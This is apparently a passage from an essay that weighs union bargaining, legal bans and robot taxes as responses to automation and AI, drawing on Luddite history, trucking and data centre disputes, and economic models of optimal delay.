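Present-day defenders of the Luddites mostly don't defend arson. Brian Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* (2023) presents the movement as a fight over who decides how machines are used, and Merchant admires unions that refuse machines on those grounds. After the 2023 screenwriters' strike, he wrote in the Los Angeles Times that humans had won the first workplace battle against AI. Gavin Mueller's *Breaking Things at Work* (2021) argues that employers have long used machines as weapons against workers. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives quotes him as saying that calling the Luddites enemies of machines is like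 saying "a boxer fights against fists".

If that is right, bargaining over a machine starts too late. The employer has already chosen the design, perhaps one that makes workers easier to monitor or replace, and the union can only argue about the terms. It must also do so before anyone knows what the machine will do, because workers may have lost their leverage by the time the effects are clear. Hyundai's union, for example, agreed that robots are essential to the company's survival before any had arrived in its plants.

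Bargaining also protects only workers covered by union contracts, about one in nine American employees. The Illinois therapy law, by contrast, protects every therapist in the state, including those who work alone. A driver requirement would protect non-union truckers as much as Teamsters.

The second argument is stronger. A union can deal with some of the uncertainty by signing short contracts, asking for trials, or reserving the right to reopen the terms, but it can do nothing in a workplace where it has no members. The Canadian think tank's account of Foodora, a food delivery company, shows how weak even a new union can be. Couriers in Toronto won the right to unionise in 2020, partly to gain a say over the app that managed them, and Foodora soon closed its Canadian business. It had to pay a significant sum, but the couriers never got to bargain over the app. But a ban on the app would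 presumably have ended the same jobs.

Passing a law also depends on organised labour more than this argument suggests. The Teamsters twice persuaded California's legislature to pass a bill, and the same governor vetoed it both times. Workers without a union would have found it hard to get that far.

### Can the work go elsewhere?

Don Slaiman, an official of the electrical workers' union near Washington, argues that if unions always refuse data centres, the jobs will go to states where unions are weaker. This is the usual objection to blocking, and it fits the case of the Wiltshire shearmen, who kept out machines while the woollen trade moved to Yorkshire.

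The objection is a good one for data centres. A company can serve customers in Ohio from a building in another state. It can't build just anywhere, though, because it needs cheap power, land and fast connections, and as more places refuse, fewer good sites are left. Superior adopted its pause when a data centre was coming to its neighbour, which suggests that local people also expect projects to move.

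The objection is much weaker for services that someone must provide locally. Goods for a shop in Fresno have to travel on California's roads, whatever the rules are in Texas. If California required drivers, a trucking company could run driverless trucks to the state line but would need a driver from there on. A few warehouses might leave the state because of higher freight costs, but trucks would still have to bring in groceries. Taxi rides, hospital care and building work are similar. Therapy no longer quite belongs in this group, because a client in Chicago can talk to software that runs anywhere.

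A ban is most likely to hold for physical work in a fixed place and least likely for office work, where AI is now displacing people. A state could forbid its insurers from using AI to process claims, but it would struggle to stop them from buying the service from a company elsewhere.

A ban gives up the same benefits wherever it applies. Chris Urmson, the head of the self-driving truck company Aurora, told Axios that trucking is "a very dangerous job" and bad for drivers' health. Waymo's own researchers reported in 2025 that its cars had about 80 percent fewer crashes involving injuries than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Those cars were taxis in a few cities, not 40-ton trucks on motorways, and Waymo has an interest in the result. But if self-driving trucks turn out to be anywhere near as safe, a rule that delays them by ten years will lead to deaths they would have prevented, and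 supporters of the rule have to weigh those deaths against the drivers' livelihoods. They could reasonably answer that a safety operator might prevent some crashes too, at least while the trucks are new.

Polls now show that many people want to block new data centres, so critics of blocking can no longer say that the public opposes it. In one national survey cited by Labor Notes, an estimated 75 percent of people oppose new data centres in their own county, and in an Ohio poll that Trapnell reports, 71 percent favoured a temporary ban on building them. Petrillo's recording ban never had nearly as much support. But these polls don't show support for keeping AI out of workplaces, because people may object to a data centre that raises their electricity bill and still want to use the AI that runs in it.

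### Is there an economic case for slowing automation?

Economists who favour some restraint mostly recommend a tax or a slower pace rather than a ban. The policies they recommend vary with their reasons.

Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), ask how high a tax on robots should be if a government cares about inequality. They assume that the government can tax income but can't tell why someone earns little. Taxing high earners more to compensate people whom robots have made poorer discourages work. A tax on robots narrows the gap in pay before income tax, so the government needs to redistribute less. But it also leads firms to forgo some robots that would have been worth having.

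A small tax does little damage, because the first robots that firms give up are the ones that were barely worth buying. A larger tax rules out better and better robots. In a simplified version, a tax rate *t* brings a benefit of *b* × *t* from lower inequality and a cost of ½ *c* × *t*² from lost robots, so the best rate is

*t* = *b* / *c*.

The best tax is therefore above zero, but low if firms readily cut back on robots when the price rises (a large *c*). Costinot and Werning used American evidence on how robots had affected wages to estimate the best tax at between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's price.

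A tax that low wouldn't save many jobs. Even if the 3.7 percent applied to the machine's whole $24 cost, it would raise the cost to about $24.90, and the imaginary firm would still automate. The tax would delay each purchase by about four months if the machine's cost fell by 10 percent a year, and by less than three weeks if it halved every year. The estimate is also based on industrial robots, and generative AI may affect a different part of the wage scale.

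Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, in *Inefficient Automation* (2025), find that even a government that doesn't care about inequality has a reason to slow automation. They assume that displaced workers take a long time to move into new work and can't borrow enough to live on meanwhile. Automation then tends to have costs early on, while people are between jobs, and benefits later. If it costs $100,000 now and brings in $150,000 in ten years, a firm that can borrow at 4 percent values the later sum at about $101,000 today, so it goes ahead. A displaced worker who is short of money might discount the future at 8 percent, which makes the same sum worth only about $69,000 today. The firm automates too early because it discounts future gains less than the workers who bear the cost.

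They conclude that the government should slow automation while workers are moving to other jobs and leave it alone in the long run. This reason for delay would largely disappear if the government could lend or give displaced workers enough to live on. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles similarly favor taxing robots only until the workers who are now too old to change occupation have retired.

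The November 2026 paper by Levy Yeyati, which found that faster adoption drives more displaced workers out of the labour force, also calculates how large the gains from AI would have to be to justify the faster pace. The model assumes that AI eventually takes over 35 percent of work tasks regardless of the pace, that it has already taken over a tenth of that share, and that retraining and similar routes can move at most 2.6 percent of the workforce into new jobs each year. Under these assumptions, shortening the main period of adoption from 14.6 years to 4.4 is worthwhile only if AI would raise labour productivity by at least another 7.2 percent.

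Whether it does is uncertain. Levy Yeyati compares the threshold with two scenarios based on OECD research. The faster path is worse if AI adds 4.1 percent, as in the first scenario, but better if it adds 9.4 percent, as in the second. A third scenario, based on the hours workers say AI saves them, puts the gain at only 1.4 percent, which would make the faster path a clear mistake.

The threshold depends heavily on two assumptions. It falls to 3.8 percent if AI eventually takes over 25 percent of tasks, and rises to 9.9 percent if AI takes over 45 percent. Doubling the capacity for retraining cuts the threshold to 3.4 percent, low enough for fast adoption to be worthwhile in both OECD scenarios. A government that doesn't want to slow AI could therefore spend on retraining instead, if it can find enough teachers and useful things to teach. The calculation gives displaced workers' losses no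 extra weight, so the threshold should be higher for anyone who thinks those losses matter more than other people's gains.

None of these models supports a permanent ban. In Levy Yeyati's model, AI ends up doing the same amount of work on either path, and the benefit comes from spreading the displacement over more years. Of the present-day attempts, a driver requirement would come closest to this if it had an end date, giving truckers time to retire or retrain before the technology was allowed in. Bomey reports no end date for the Teamsters' version. Data centre moratoria do usually expire, but they slow construction where local people are worried about water and power, which has little to do with where workers are losing their jobs.
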